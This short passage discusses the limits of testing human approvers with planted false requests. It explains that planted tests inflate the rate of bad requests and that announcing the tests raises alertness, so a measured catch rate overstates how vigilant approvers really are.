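The design can't reproduce a harm rate of one in a thousand for someone who sees 12 requests a year, because even one false request is a large share of what she sees. Telling people that tests are coming will also make them more alert than usual. Both effects raise the measured catch rate, so a low rate would be hard to dismiss, but a high rate would still leave some doubt about whether an approver would notice a bad request after several years without one.
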